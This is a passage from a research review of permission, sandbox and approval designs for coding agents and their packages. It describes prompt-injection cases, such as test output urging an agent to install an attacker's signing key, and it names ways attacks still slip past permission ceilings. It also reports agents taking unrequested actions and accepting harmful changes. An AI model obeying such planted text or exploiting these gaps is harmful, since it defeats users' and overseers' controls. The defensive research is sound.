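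An attacker has planted code among the project's test files, perhaps through a compromised package. When the runner starts the tests, this code prints an official-looking note in which the attacker claims that a signing key has changed and asks the reader to put a new key in `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker supplied the new key and could use it to forge login tokens.

A denylist would probably allow the edit, because the target is an ordinary source file. A single policy tailored to the task would also allow it, since the repair requires writing in `src`. Under CapScope, the runner has no write permission, so the harness blocks the edit, while the patcher can still do its job. However, the runner could pass the attacker's request to the orchestrator, which might then ask the patcher to carry it out.

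### The 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope into Pi, an open-source harness, and gave it five small Python projects with one bug each. They planted the same kind of instruction in five places: a README, an instruction file for agents, a skill file (a reusable prompt stored in the project), a comment in the source code and the output of the tests. The instruction asked the agent to do something the repair didn't require, either running a program in the project or writing to a project file. They ran every combination three times under each of four sets of limits, using the same model (qwen3.5-flash) and the same division of labour among the agents throughout.

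| Limits on the agents | Injected action happened | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 runs | 145 seconds |
| Fixed denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The denylist was practically useless because the injected actions looked like normal work. The policy for the whole task helped somewhat. CapScope helped far more, by blocking injected actions rather than by making the model more careful. The model attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs with CapScope, and the harness let it through in three of those.

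Much of CapScope's benefit probably came from giving the orchestrator very few permissions. Under CapScope, 30 fewer attacks succeeded than under the single task policy, and the README, the instruction file and the skill file, which the orchestrator normally reads, account for 22 of those 30. The example with the runner is slightly misleading here, because instructions in test output succeeded in only 4 of 15 runs under the single task policy and in none under CapScope.

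All three successful attacks used the instruction file for agents. Bouras and colleagues identify two ways an attack can still get through. A sub-agent may receive a wider permission than it needs, such as a whole folder when it needs one file. Planted text can also influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, leading it to request a permission the attacker wants. An attacker who knew about CapScope would presumably try to use the second way.

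Completed repairs fell only slightly, from 72 to 68, and the difference could easily be due to chance. CapScope did as well as the single task policy. In two of its seven failures, the ceiling left out a write permission that the repair needed. In two others, the runner worked out the correct repair, but the orchestrator didn't pass it to an agent that could make it. The remaining three runs ended with passing tests but reached the 15-minute time limit.

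The extra time is harder to interpret. In 27 of the 34 runs in which the model attempted the injected action, it tried more than once, and each refusal led to further model calls. A user watching the agent could have stopped these attempts early. Every run contained a planted instruction, so the results don't show how much CapScope would slow down ordinary work.

Five small repairs and one inexpensive model are also a narrow basis for judging the design, and none of the repairs involved large refactoring or changes to dependencies. A task such as adding charts might be harder for CapScope, because its first step would have to predict the install command before any agent had compared charting packages. If that step approved every command beginning with `npm install`, the agent could install any package in the registry.

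CapScope also doesn't keep data secret. Its read permissions apply to the harness's file-reading tool, but permitted commands such as `grep` can search outside the approved folders. An agent allowed to read one file and write another can also copy data from the first to the second.

### Fixing the plan as well

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's steps in advance along with its permissions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning model that receives only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a program. A separate model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and fills in values the plan needs. An interpreter runs the program and applies rules about which data may go where. Planted text can therefore change a value, such as the name of a hotel, but it can't add a step.

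Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings while encountering planted instructions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's results for two models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of 963 attacks succeeded, and with o4-mini one did. The o4-mini agent completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of its tasks, depending on the area. The Gemini agent completed about half in three areas but only 1.4% in travel.

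A plan written in advance doesn't suit work in which each result determines the next step. An agent fixing a failed test can't know which file to change until it has read the error. Foerster and colleagues faced the same problem when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen. Their planner has to write branches for everything it might encounter, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. Its plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than 4 branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without these restrictions.

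Attackers could also steer an agent into the wrong branch. In one attack, a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement led the agent to the attacker's website through a step the plan allowed. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's rules about data, partly because a mouse click has no fixed meaning a rule could check. Shell commands have clearer meanings than clicks, so these results may be too pessimistic for coding agents. But a complete plan for debugging would probably still need a great many branches.

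### Limits that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent with rules about tool names and arguments, which can change as the agent learns what the task involves. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. When the list turns out to require a Slack message, a language model proposes a rule that permits one. Once the agent has found the recipient's Slack name, the model narrows the rule to that person.

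A solver, which is a program for deciding logical questions, compares every proposed policy with the current one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent automatically accepts a new policy *P*′ only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any rule that widens the agent's permissions requires approval. If another email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model might propose a rule that allows it, but the solver would detect that the rule widens those permissions.

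On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of the policy automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore mostly measure how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, and provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so such reviews might be manageable, but a coding agent may well need expansions more often because it discovers much of its task as it goes.

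Rules that check each call separately can miss an attack whose steps all look acceptable. Hegelich and colleagues tested an idealized task policy on 12 five-step attacks, and it missed four. Their harness, which also tracks how data moves through shared files, stopped all 12. But they designed both the harness and the attacks, so the comparison favours their approach.

An agent can also keep a permission after it no longer needs it. PORTICO, described in *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), withdraws a temporary permission when the part of the task that needed it is finished. In one example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file and its test, and a contract written before the task lets it request the second file.

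If the agent asks for access to a file, PORTICO creates a handle that the agent must use to read or edit it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle, and knowing the file's name isn't enough to get access. The handle is closer to a true capability than CapScope's table is. The agent can't keep a permission open or close one just by making claims about its progress, because PORTICO relies on events it can observe, such as a test that PORTICO itself started.

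Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants but never withdrew them. When the agent tried to use an old permission, PORTICO blocked it in all 10 runs and the other version allowed it in all 10. This confirms that the mechanism works, but the design nearly guarantees that result, and the test doesn't show how often old permissions lead to harm.

Withdrawing permissions lowered the completion rate. On 37 small coding tasks, run five times each, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed allowlist. Without temporary permissions, the success rate was 21%. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while a version that kept its permissions completed all 42. Some contracts had withdrawn a permission too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again. PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in any of these tests,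 but the same contracts defined what was forbidden. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts took to write.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes signed tokens that each allow one action on one resource, for a limited time and number of calls. An agent can pass on a token only with the same or tighter limits. For the charts, a harness could combine these ideas by allowing one installation and withdrawing that permission before the tests begin.

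### Programs that a compiler can check

Another approach has the agent write a small program instead of making separate tool calls. A type checker can then examine the program before it runs. *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, 2024) proposed such a system, called Bastion. For each agent and task, a policy supplies a set of commands, such as reading and writing files in certain folders. The agent's program may combine those commands but can't call anything else.

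In an example from a talk proposal by Omar and colleagues, a second AI decides which access the task doesn't require. The agent receives its usual access minus whatever the second AI removes, so even a badly mistaken decision can't give the agent more than its usual access. The proposal reports no experiments.

Odersky and colleagues have built and tested a related system, TACIT, for the language Scala. Its compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use, and it rejects unsafe code before the code runs. Secret data sits in a wrapper, and the agent can apply only functions that hold no capabilities:

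```scala
val key = readClassified("key.txt")
key.map(text => text.length)               // accepted
key.map(text => { out.write(text); 0 })    // rejected
```

The compiler rejects the last line because the function uses `out`, a capability for writing to a file. If the agent prints the result of the second line, the user sees the number but the model receives only asterisks. A separate model that the user trusts can summarize secret documents, and its summaries stay in the wrapper too. This design addresses a problem that CapScope leaves open, in which an agent leaks a secret by combining a permitted read with a permitted write.

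In 131 trials with each of two models, TACIT let no secrets leak. The trials included planted instructions and users who asked for the secrets directly. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

Writing Scala had little effect on performance in ordinary coding. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with normal tools. On AgentDojo, TACIT and CaMeL each stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks across two models. The o4-mini agent completed 53% of its office tasks with TACIT and 81% with CaMeL, a gap that Odersky and colleagues understate when they describe the two systems' task performance as comparable.

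The Endo Familiar demonstration takes capabilities more literally than CapScope or Progent. Its agent holds references to the things it may use, whereas an agent under the other two supplies names for the harness to check. An agent adding charts could hold a reference to the reporting tool's folder but none to the developer's keys. The demonstration shows that such an agent is possible, but not how often it would finish its tasks or resist attacks.

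| Design | What it limits | Evidence from coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CapScope | Each agent's tool calls | Five small repairs under attack |
| CaMeL | The steps of the plan and where data may go | None |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | None, though one test ran office tasks in a coding agent |
| PORTICO | Tool calls, for as long as a subtask needs them | Small test projects and 14 tasks in real projects |
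| Bastion | The commands in an agent's program | None |
| TACIT | The capabilities in an agent's program | 300 real issues, and leak tests in one sample project |
| Endo Familiar | The references an agent holds | A demonstration |

These results don't show which design is best. Rashidi, who surveyed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and their tools, found that researchers almost never compare permission systems with sandboxes on a shared benchmark. CaMeL, Progent and TACIT were all tested on AgentDojo, but it contains no coding tasks, and Shi and colleagues tested Progent with different models from those used for the other two. Rashidi also points to a risk that exists even without an attacker. In one study, agents took harmless actions that nobody had requested in up to 17.1% of cases, and none of the permission papers in the survey addressed this. A design like CapScope would presumably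 block the ones outside the ceiling.

### What a permitted command can run

All these designs control what the agent requests, but a malicious package can act without going through the agent. Suppose the harness lets the agent run `npm test`. The command starts a process that imports the reporting tool, the charting package and its thirty dependencies, and all of that code runs with the process's access. In Miller's terms, the agent has permission to run one command, but its authority includes everything that the code run by that command can do.

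The signing key example shows how large this gap is. The attacker's test file prints a note asking the runner to replace the key. But `pytest` runs the test file as a program, so unless a sandbox prevents it, the file could replace the key without involving the model. CapScope would detect only a permitted call to `pytest`. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an allowed test command can run untrusted code from the project, and they say that a process sandbox remains necessary. Their result of 3 in 75 therefore measures protection against misleading text, which an attacker who can already run code has little need for.

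The other designs have the same gap. Shi and colleagues check tool calls because all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through them. But the text of `npm test` stays the same when someone hijacks a dependency, so a rule that checks the text can't detect the hijack. Santos-Grueiro excludes file and network access that bypasses PORTICO's tools. A fixed plan like CaMeL's can determine when the tests run, but not what the tested code does.

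Odersky and colleagues note that the compiler's checks don't cover programs the agent starts outside Scala, so protection then depends on the list of permitted commands. They recommend permitting only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`. But `sbt`, Scala's build tool, routinely runs code from the project and its packages.

A harness could narrow the gap by running each agent's commands in a sandbox that matches the agent's permissions. The runner's tests could then read `src` but not change it, and the attacker's file couldn't replace the key. Hegelich and colleagues move in this direction with checks when processes start, files open and connections begin. Before they adjusted their harness to the results, it blocked 94% of the test attacks and none of the 120 harmless actions. A language model acting as judge blocked every attack, but also 98% of the harmless actions.

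Even a sandbox made for one agent gives every package inside it the same access, so the charting package could still read a database password that the tests need. Preventing this requires limits on each package, but research on agents has mostly developed separately from research on packages. Odersky and colleagues mention Gradient, a related system that tracks capabilities in types to defend against malicious packages, but they designed TACIT for code that the agent writes.

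Endo's approach could in principle cover both agents and packages, because the same kind of reference can limit either one, provided the package is loaded in its own compartment. But if one of the agent's references lets it start an ordinary Node.js process, every package in that process gets the process's full access.

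## Who decides what a newly added package may do?

A system could combine limits on agents with limits on packages when an agent adds a package. The package would start with no access. The agent could give it some of the access the agent holds for its task, but would have to ask someone else for anything more. Nobody appears to have built this whole arrangement, although many of its parts exist.

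### A rule for passing on access

Let *T* be the access that the agent may pass on during its task, which can't exceed what the agent itself holds. Let *R*(*p*) be the access that package *p* asks for and *G*(*p*) the access it gets. At first, *G*(*p*) is empty. The agent may grant anything in *R*(*p*) ∩ *T*. The remainder, *R*(*p*) ∖ *T*, becomes a request to a decider outside the agent. If that decider approves an extra set *E*(*p*), the rule is

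*G*(*p*) ⊆ *T* ∪ *E*(*p*).

The same rule applies one level down. If *p* brings in a dependency *q*, then *p* can pass on only what it holds:

*G*(*q*) ⊆ *G*(*p*) ∪ *E*(*q*).

A planted instruction could still lead the agent to give the charting package everything in *T*, so *T* should be much smaller than the agent's own access. An agent that edits source code needs write access to it, but has little reason to give a package that access. Someone could set *T* in the kind of task contract that PORTICO uses. Santos-Grueiro's system can already take restrictions on dependencies from such a contract, but it gives permissions only to the agent, not to the packages the agent adds.

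The rule by Ferreira and colleagues has the same form. If package *A* imports package *B*, *A* needs at least the permissions of *B*, or *P*(*B*) ⊆ *P*(*A*). But here package owners declare the permissions, and the system compares them at each import. If a package deep in the tree needs to start other programs, every package above it must have that permission too, or the import fails. In the combined design, an outside decider could give the permission to the deep package alone.

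That is narrower, but the packages above could still call the deep one and use its access. NodeShield's list for reviewers therefore includes the permissions of a package's dependencies, although NodeShield limits the package itself to what its own code needs. Cornelissen and Balliu tested a known exploit against `mobile-icon-resizer` that needed file access. NodeShield blocked it because the package itself did not have that access, though some of its dependencies did. The exploit would have worked if NodeShield had enforced the reviewers' list instead.

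A subset test also requires comparably fine-grained permissions. Suppose *T* covers one folder of fonts. NodeShield has a single permission for the whole file system, which is not a subset of one folder, so the agent would have to refuse it even to a package that needs only a font. A reference to the folder avoids this problem because the agent can pass that same reference to the package.

| Part of the design | Present state |
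|---|---|
| Packages start with no access to files or the network | LavaMoat is in use, NodeShield is a prototype |
| Limits on an agent for one task | Prototypes such as CapScope and PORTICO |
| Comparing a package's grant with the agent's limits | Design only |
| Requests to someone outside the agent | Prototypes for the agent's own actions, design only for packages |
| A list of permissions stored with the project | LavaMoat's policy file, NodeShield's permission list |
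| Refusing to start the program where nothing enforces the list | Each project has to arrange this itself |

### The charting package, from first install to production

Suppose the agent may read the reporting tool's folder, edit the tool's source code and dependency list, and run its tests in a sandbox without network access. The only permission the agent may pass on to packages is read access to the project's `fonts` folder.

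The agent adds the charting package, and a separate process downloads it with its thirty dependencies. None of them has any access yet. During the first test run, the package tries to read a font from the operating system's font folder, and one of its dependencies tries to read an environment variable that controls coloured output. The software that enforces the limits refuses both and records the attempts. The agent then passes the charting package a read-only reference to one font file in the project, which *T* allows. It leaves the environment variable blocked because the charts work without it. So far the agent has not had to ask anyone for access. If it had picked a package that needs `canvas`, it would have had to ask for permission to load native code or choose another package.

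Three months later, an agent is updating the project's dependencies. The new version of the charting package tries to download fonts from its publisher's server. *T* includes no network access, so the request goes to the reporting tool's maintainer. The maintainer sees the old and new versions, the font file the package can already read, the address it would contact and the line of code that would contact it. The publisher's explanation appears separately, since an attacker could have written it. The maintainer refuses because the tool already has its font. The agent can keep the old version or, if the charts still work, use the new one without network access.

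Ferreira and colleagues suggest something similar for npm. The package manager would not install an update that requires more permissions until a developer confirmed it. They didn't test this part of their design. A hijacked release might request no new permissions and try to connect to the network anyway. The enforcing software would block the attempt, and the maintainer would see a record of it.

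The maintainer should see what access they are granting, but approval prompts in current agents tend to show the command instead. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an installation in the code of Vite, a web development tool. Claude Code's prompt showed the exact install command, but approving it also let a script run and write a file. The researchers compared 111 approval records with what the approved actions did. In 40 cases, the explicit fields of the record left out at least one kind of effect, such as writing files or using the network. When the researchers also took into account what a command of that type normally does, the number fell to 17. They could predict many of the remaining effects from the project's own files before approval, but a policy based on those predictions required another approval in nearly every case.

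A later version of the charting package brings in an image compressor that starts a separate program. The charting package has access only to a font file, so it can't give the compressor permission to do this. The agent can run the test command, but *T* does not let it give packages the right to start programs. A new process escapes the limits that NodeShield and LavaMoat place on each package, so the request should go to both the maintainer and whoever is responsible for the machines. They refuse it after seeing how the compressor entered the project and that the charting package could also use it to run programs. If the images are too large, the reporting tool can compress them itself after the charting package returns them, using a sandboxed process that takes one image and returns another.

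Finally, someone proposes to merge the agent's work into the production version. The reviewer sees the lockfile entries, the line that passes text and a font to the charting package, and the list of permissions. The agent has no access to the live service, so *T* is empty for production and the agent can't grant anything there. The people who run the service supply the font file.

The reviewer should also check whether any permission has a different effect in production. Suppose the agent had looser limits and let the mail package read environment variables to get a test running. Those variables contained invented passwords in the sandbox, but in production they include the real database password. The reviewer should refuse that permission and have the reporting tool pass the mail package the one setting it needs.

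### A grant that follows the code

The agent's limits can end with its task. For example, CapScope sets a new ceiling for every session, and Bouras and colleagues don't let permissions accumulate from one task to the next. But the charting package remains after the task and runs on the developer's machine, the build server and the live service, where the agent's sandbox doesn't restrict it.

The permissions therefore have to be stored with the project, and every machine has to enforce them. Cornelissen and Balliu add theirs to the software bill of materials. For the charting package, a record might look like this (the format is invented):

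```json
{
  "package": "chart-package",
  "version": "2.0.4",
  "contents": "<hash from the lockfile>",
  "grant": { "read": ["fonts/report.ttf"] },
  "source": "within the task's limits"
}
```

The hash ties the grant to one set of files. A new version doesn't match the hash, so the grant lapses until someone renews it. A project could renew it automatically if the new version requires no more access than the old one. That would save work but let a hijacked release keep the access the package already had.

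Tying an approval to a single file is not enough, because the approved operation may also read other files that can change. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied 20 public repositories in which an approved file, usually one that describes an automatic build or deployment, relies on other files. In their history, 542 commits changed at least one file that the approved operation reads, but 296 of those commits (54.6%) left the approved file untouched, so a check of its hash would have missed them. In one demonstration, Hossen's edit to a file outside the approved one gave a deployed program permission to write to cloud storage. In another, a one-line edit reduced the number of people who must approve high-risk changes from one to zero. Hossen deliberately chose repositories whose approved files rely on others, so the percentage is weak evidence about simpler projects.

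The same thing could happen to the reporting tool. Someone could leave the approved permission list unchanged but edit the start script to launch the tool with plain Node.js, which ignores the list. An approval should therefore also cover the lockfile, the start script and the settings of the enforcing software. Hossen calls an approval sound if it covers every repository file that the operation is set up to read, and exact if it also covers no others. Approving a whole commit is always sound, but any later edit then ends the approval, even a spelling correction in the documentation. With an exact set of files, only about one commit in ten would have required a new approval.

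Deciding which files an approval record should cover is harder than computing their hash. Hossen asked Claude Code and Codex CLI to produce such records. In 59 of 62 runs, the agents included every file that a manual audit had identified, and they almost always computed the hash correctly. But in two of the three failures, the agent recorded an approval for a deployment with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from text files, without including any Terraform files. Agents also named up to five different sets of files for the same task. Hossen recommends treating the agent's list as a proposal and checking it against the deployment tool's record or a fixed list in the repository. The check should also compute the hash itself.

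### Who should answer the request?

The developer who gave the agent its task knows best what the task requires. But people often approve things they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a scripted, simulated day. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants had to approve or refuse each action. Others answered only when a model referred an action to them. The rest wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

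| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 60% | 96 of 238 |
| A model, which referred some actions to the user | 54% | 142 of 308 |
| Rules the user wrote in advance | 40% | 133 of 199 |

Written rules gave the least protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They therefore had to make most of the decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. The model had referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, so the failures in that group came entirely from their answers.

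Some approvals were reasonable. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is hardly dangerous. Yan also recruited some of the written-rules group later than everyone else, and the difference between that group and the model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Developers may be better at judging packages than these participants were at judging an assistant. Ferreira and colleagues expect so, because a developer would immediately be suspicious if a package that fills in text templates requested network access. Yan's study can't confirm that, and even developers with good judgment may stop reading the prompts after seeing enough of them.

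An organisation's policy applies even when nobody is supervising the agent, and it can forbid actions that no single developer should be able to approve. For example, a company could forbid all packages from starting programs on its build servers. But whoever writes the policy doesn't know which package an agent will pick next month or what it will need. A strict policy therefore leads to many requests for exceptions, while a loose one allows packages to do things they have no reason to do.

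The package's own declaration is easy to obtain, and its publisher presumably knows what the code does. But an attacker who controls the package also writes the declaration. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed declaration for agents' tools that lists each operation, the permissions it needs and a time limit. The paper presents this as an illustration, not validated in production. A signature would show who made the declaration but not whether it is accurate, and the person who hijacked axios could have published a new declaration through the maintainer's account. Honest publishers can also request too many permissions, as Ferreira and colleagues note from experience with Android apps.

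A declaration is still useful as a request. *Scan Before You Install* (2026), which examines add-on instructions for agents, recommends keeping the access an add-on's author claims separate from the permissions the system enforces. If the charting package declares that it needs no access, the system can enforce that, and the maintainer has a reason to look at any later version that declares it needs the network.

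Permissions can also come from observing what a package does, which is how Cesarano and colleagues produce GoLeash's policies. The records are fairly easy to read, since half of the 441 active packages in Kubernetes used no more than three categories of access. But the method relies on packages behaving well during the recording. If the charting package is already malicious and steals keys during the recorded tests, the theft is recorded as normal behaviour unless the reviewer notices it. The recording also misses malware that waits for a particular customer's machine, as in the Copay attack, but GoLeash can still block it later.

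Cornelissen and Balliu prefer to infer permissions from the code, because running a program without restrictions to record its behaviour may mean running malware. Their prototype searches for imports and for words such as "fetch", "eval" and "process". It may grant a permission because one of those words appears in a piece of text, and if malware's code is readable, it grants every permission the malware uses. Even a perfect record of how an older version of `node-ipc` behaved wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the package already had the access the attacker needed.

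Observation is safer if the agent runs the package with no access and treats everything the package tries to do as a request. The agent would learn that the charting package tries to load a font without giving it access to the whole disk for the test. NodeShield can already stop a program at its first violation, or raise an error and let the program continue if it can. Some packages would stop at the first refusal, so the agent might need several runs to find all the requests.

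A second model could read these requests much faster than a person, but it may also read text that the attacker wrote, such as a documentation page that explains why a charting package needs to start programs. Its mistakes can also be hard to predict. In a separate test, Yan had a model sort tools into categories from their names and descriptions, then simulated a rule that blocked one category at a time. Because of the model's labels, 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped got through. When asked repeatedly about ten difficult tools, the model gave inconsistent action labels for five of them. None of the descriptions was deliberately misleading.

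CapScope's preflight model avoids planted text by working before the agent reads the project's files, but at that point nobody knows which charting package the agent will choose. A model that reviews packages has to look at the package, or at least at the access it requires. The safest design would let this model refuse a request or refer it to a person, but not approve access outside *T*. Its errors could then cause delays and missing features, but couldn't give the charting package new access.

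Both the publisher's declaration and the recorded behaviour can serve as reasons to ask for approval or refuse. The organisation can rule out the most dangerous permissions in advance. The person responsible for the resource, who may not be the person who started the agent, then decides on the remaining requests. For example, the developer can decide about the project's fonts, but whoever runs the live service should decide about its database.

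### Mistakes in the rules themselves

All of this depends on someone writing *T* correctly, and researchers have barely studied what happens when *T* is wrong. Rashidi found that every paper on enforcement in the survey assumes that a trustworthy person has written the right policy, and tests only whether the system enforces it. None examined rules that contradict each other, or rules that are too broad, whether by accident or because narrow ones take longer to write.

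Rashidi thinks such errors are plausibly at least as dangerous as failures of enforcement. The main evidence offered is Chen and Lin's study of real denylists, most of which blocked one command but missed another with the same effect. But such lists are unusually hard to get right, so the study doesn't show how often people would make mistakes with package permissions.

*Scanning the Harness* (2026) offers some evidence from other kinds of settings. It found 67 agent setups, 2.5% of those it examined, with rules that allowed any shell command or gave broad access to a program that can run code. For example, a rule that permits every command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, though it looks like permission to use one tool. Some projects may have needed such a rule, so not all 67 are necessarily mistakes.

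Of the 1,063 setups that configured outside tool servers, 24.5% named a package to run without fixing its version. Someone who approves such a setup also approves every version the package's publisher releases later.

Even a rule written by an expert can miss cases it was meant to stop. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) presents a hook for Claude Code that stops the agent from downloading a script and feeding it straight into a shell. The hook parses each command, which is more reliable than searching for text, and it blocked all five dangerous commands in the test. But the agent can still download the script with one command and run it with the next. Monperrus points this out and says that the hook does not guarantee security. The published version also allows every command if `jq`, a program it uses to read the agent's request, isn't installed.

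The subset rule limits some of these mistakes. If an agent tries to give the charting package the whole project folder when *T* covers only the fonts, the check blocks the extra access. But if the person who wrote *T* included the whole disk by mistake, the check lets the agent pass that access to any of the thirty-one packages.

People are more likely to notice a rule that is too narrow than one that is too broad, because a broad rule doesn't break anything. In the CapScope experiment, two repairs failed because the ceiling left out a write permission, and a developer would have seen the failure at once. As developers fix the narrow rules and overlook the broad ones, a project's permissions will tend to grow.

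The enforcing software could help reverse this by recording which permissions packages use and suggesting the removal of any that no package has used for several months. That would be fairly safe for the charting package, which uses its font every month. But a permission needed only for the annual report would look unused for most of the year, and a developer who removed it might discover the mistake on the day the report is due.

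## How much useful work does confinement cost?

Confinement can cause an urgent task to fail, such as a report due that day. It can also break packages, slow the agent down, interrupt the developer, and take engineers' time to build and maintain. Companies and researchers have good figures for interruptions and delays, but much weaker ones for tasks that fail because an agent couldn't reach or install something.

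### Blocked tasks

No published experiment appears to compare the same agents on the same tasks with and without permission to install packages. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks where an agent must get an unfamiliar project running. Agents often fail at this even when they are allowed to install what they need. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), Claude Code set up 71.5% of 200 projects, while three agents built for this task set up 42.5% to 52.5%. *HerAgent* (2026) reports success rates of 80.0% to 94.0% on four benchmarks for a harness that saves checkpoints during setup, using GPT-5.4. An agent that fails in a strict sandbox might therefore have failed without the restrictions too.

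The harness makes a large difference too. On one of those benchmarks, using the same model, HerAgent succeeded with 70.4% of projects and the open-source harness OpenHands with 46.3%. A harness that handles limits badly could fail tasks that the limits would allow. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland describe such a problem at Cursor in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*. Agents kept retrying the same blocked command without asking for more access. Once the harness showed which restriction had caused the failure, the agents recovered much better, and their scores on Cursor's internal benchmark rose significantly.

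Letting agents install packages freely also has limited benefit. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), which tests agents on research code, notes that agents often install many packages when they don't know what is missing, which rarely solves the hardest problems and can create version conflicts. So a limit on installation would block some packages that the project never needed.

Switching off the network would be a poor way to measure the useful work lost to confinement, because agents also use the network to look up answers. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing documentation, blocks the internet because in 31% of runs of an earlier version, agents found the original change from which the task came. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) instead lets agents install packages online, but it runs the tests later in a fresh container without those packages or guaranteed network access. The project's files must therefore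 contain everything needed to rebuild the setup.

The evidence on file access is better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 112 small tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, with every permission request approved. Codex completed all of them, Claude Code 98%, Copilot CLI 96% and Gemini CLI 75%. In most of Gemini's failures, its built-in policy blocked access to a path outside the project. The agents used different models, and Gemini also failed 8% of the tasks inside the project, so the policy doesn't explain the whole gap between Gemini and the others.

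Codex avoided such failures by running each command in its sandbox first and asking to repeat it outside if it failed. This took 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with about 1 for Claude Code. The repeated commands also ran without a sandbox, which would not be worth it if one of them ran a malicious package.

Some packages also stop working under limits of their own. Very few did so under NodeShield, but Hardened JavaScript would probably break more.

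### Delay and rollback

Isolation usually adds little to the time an agent already takes. With NodeShield and GoLeash, programs took only slightly longer to handle requests. By comparison, Claude Code took 10 to 13 minutes on average to set up a project in *ResearchEnvBench*. Rashidi cites IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party apps from one another and adds less than 30% to the time for most requests.

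Virtual machines and repeated model calls can add more overhead. Cursor's developers rejected virtual machines on macOS because they started too slowly and used too much memory. CapScope more than doubled the average time per repair.

Another option is to let the agent act and undo the result if it is bad. To do this reliably, a sandbox has to save both its files and its running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured two existing virtual-machine sandboxes, which took about 0.8 and 1.1 seconds to save their state and 0.6 and 0.4 seconds to restore it. DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top. For programs, it keeps a frozen copy of the running process from which it can quickly start another.

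DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a snapshot, but it does this while the model is generating its next action, so the agent doesn't have to wait. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. In a test where agents explored many possible repairs and kept returning to earlier states, saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time on older systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. An agent adding charts would gain much less, because it could take one snapshot before the installation and lose about a second even on an older system.

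YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, applies the same idea to a developer's own files. It holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and takes a snapshot after each command so the agent can see what the command changed. Its read and write speeds were within 2% of those of an ordinary Linux file system. In a longer test on the Linux kernel's source code, the main delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to accept changes to more than 100,000 files at the end.

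Zhong and colleagues also gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the harmful command in ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, but the user could still have rejected them. In one of these, an installation script replaced two configuration files, and Claude considered the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation". The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so damage was easier to spot than it would be in a real project.

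Rollback can't recall a password that a package has already sent to an attacker. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command reads a file that the existing rules don't cover, and shows the file's path. It doesn't control the network.

### The developer's attention

Permission prompts are supposed to let a developer stop a dangerous action, but developers approve nearly all requests. Anthropic reports an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that developers have stopped reading, since most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer reads every request it receives and still approves about 99%.

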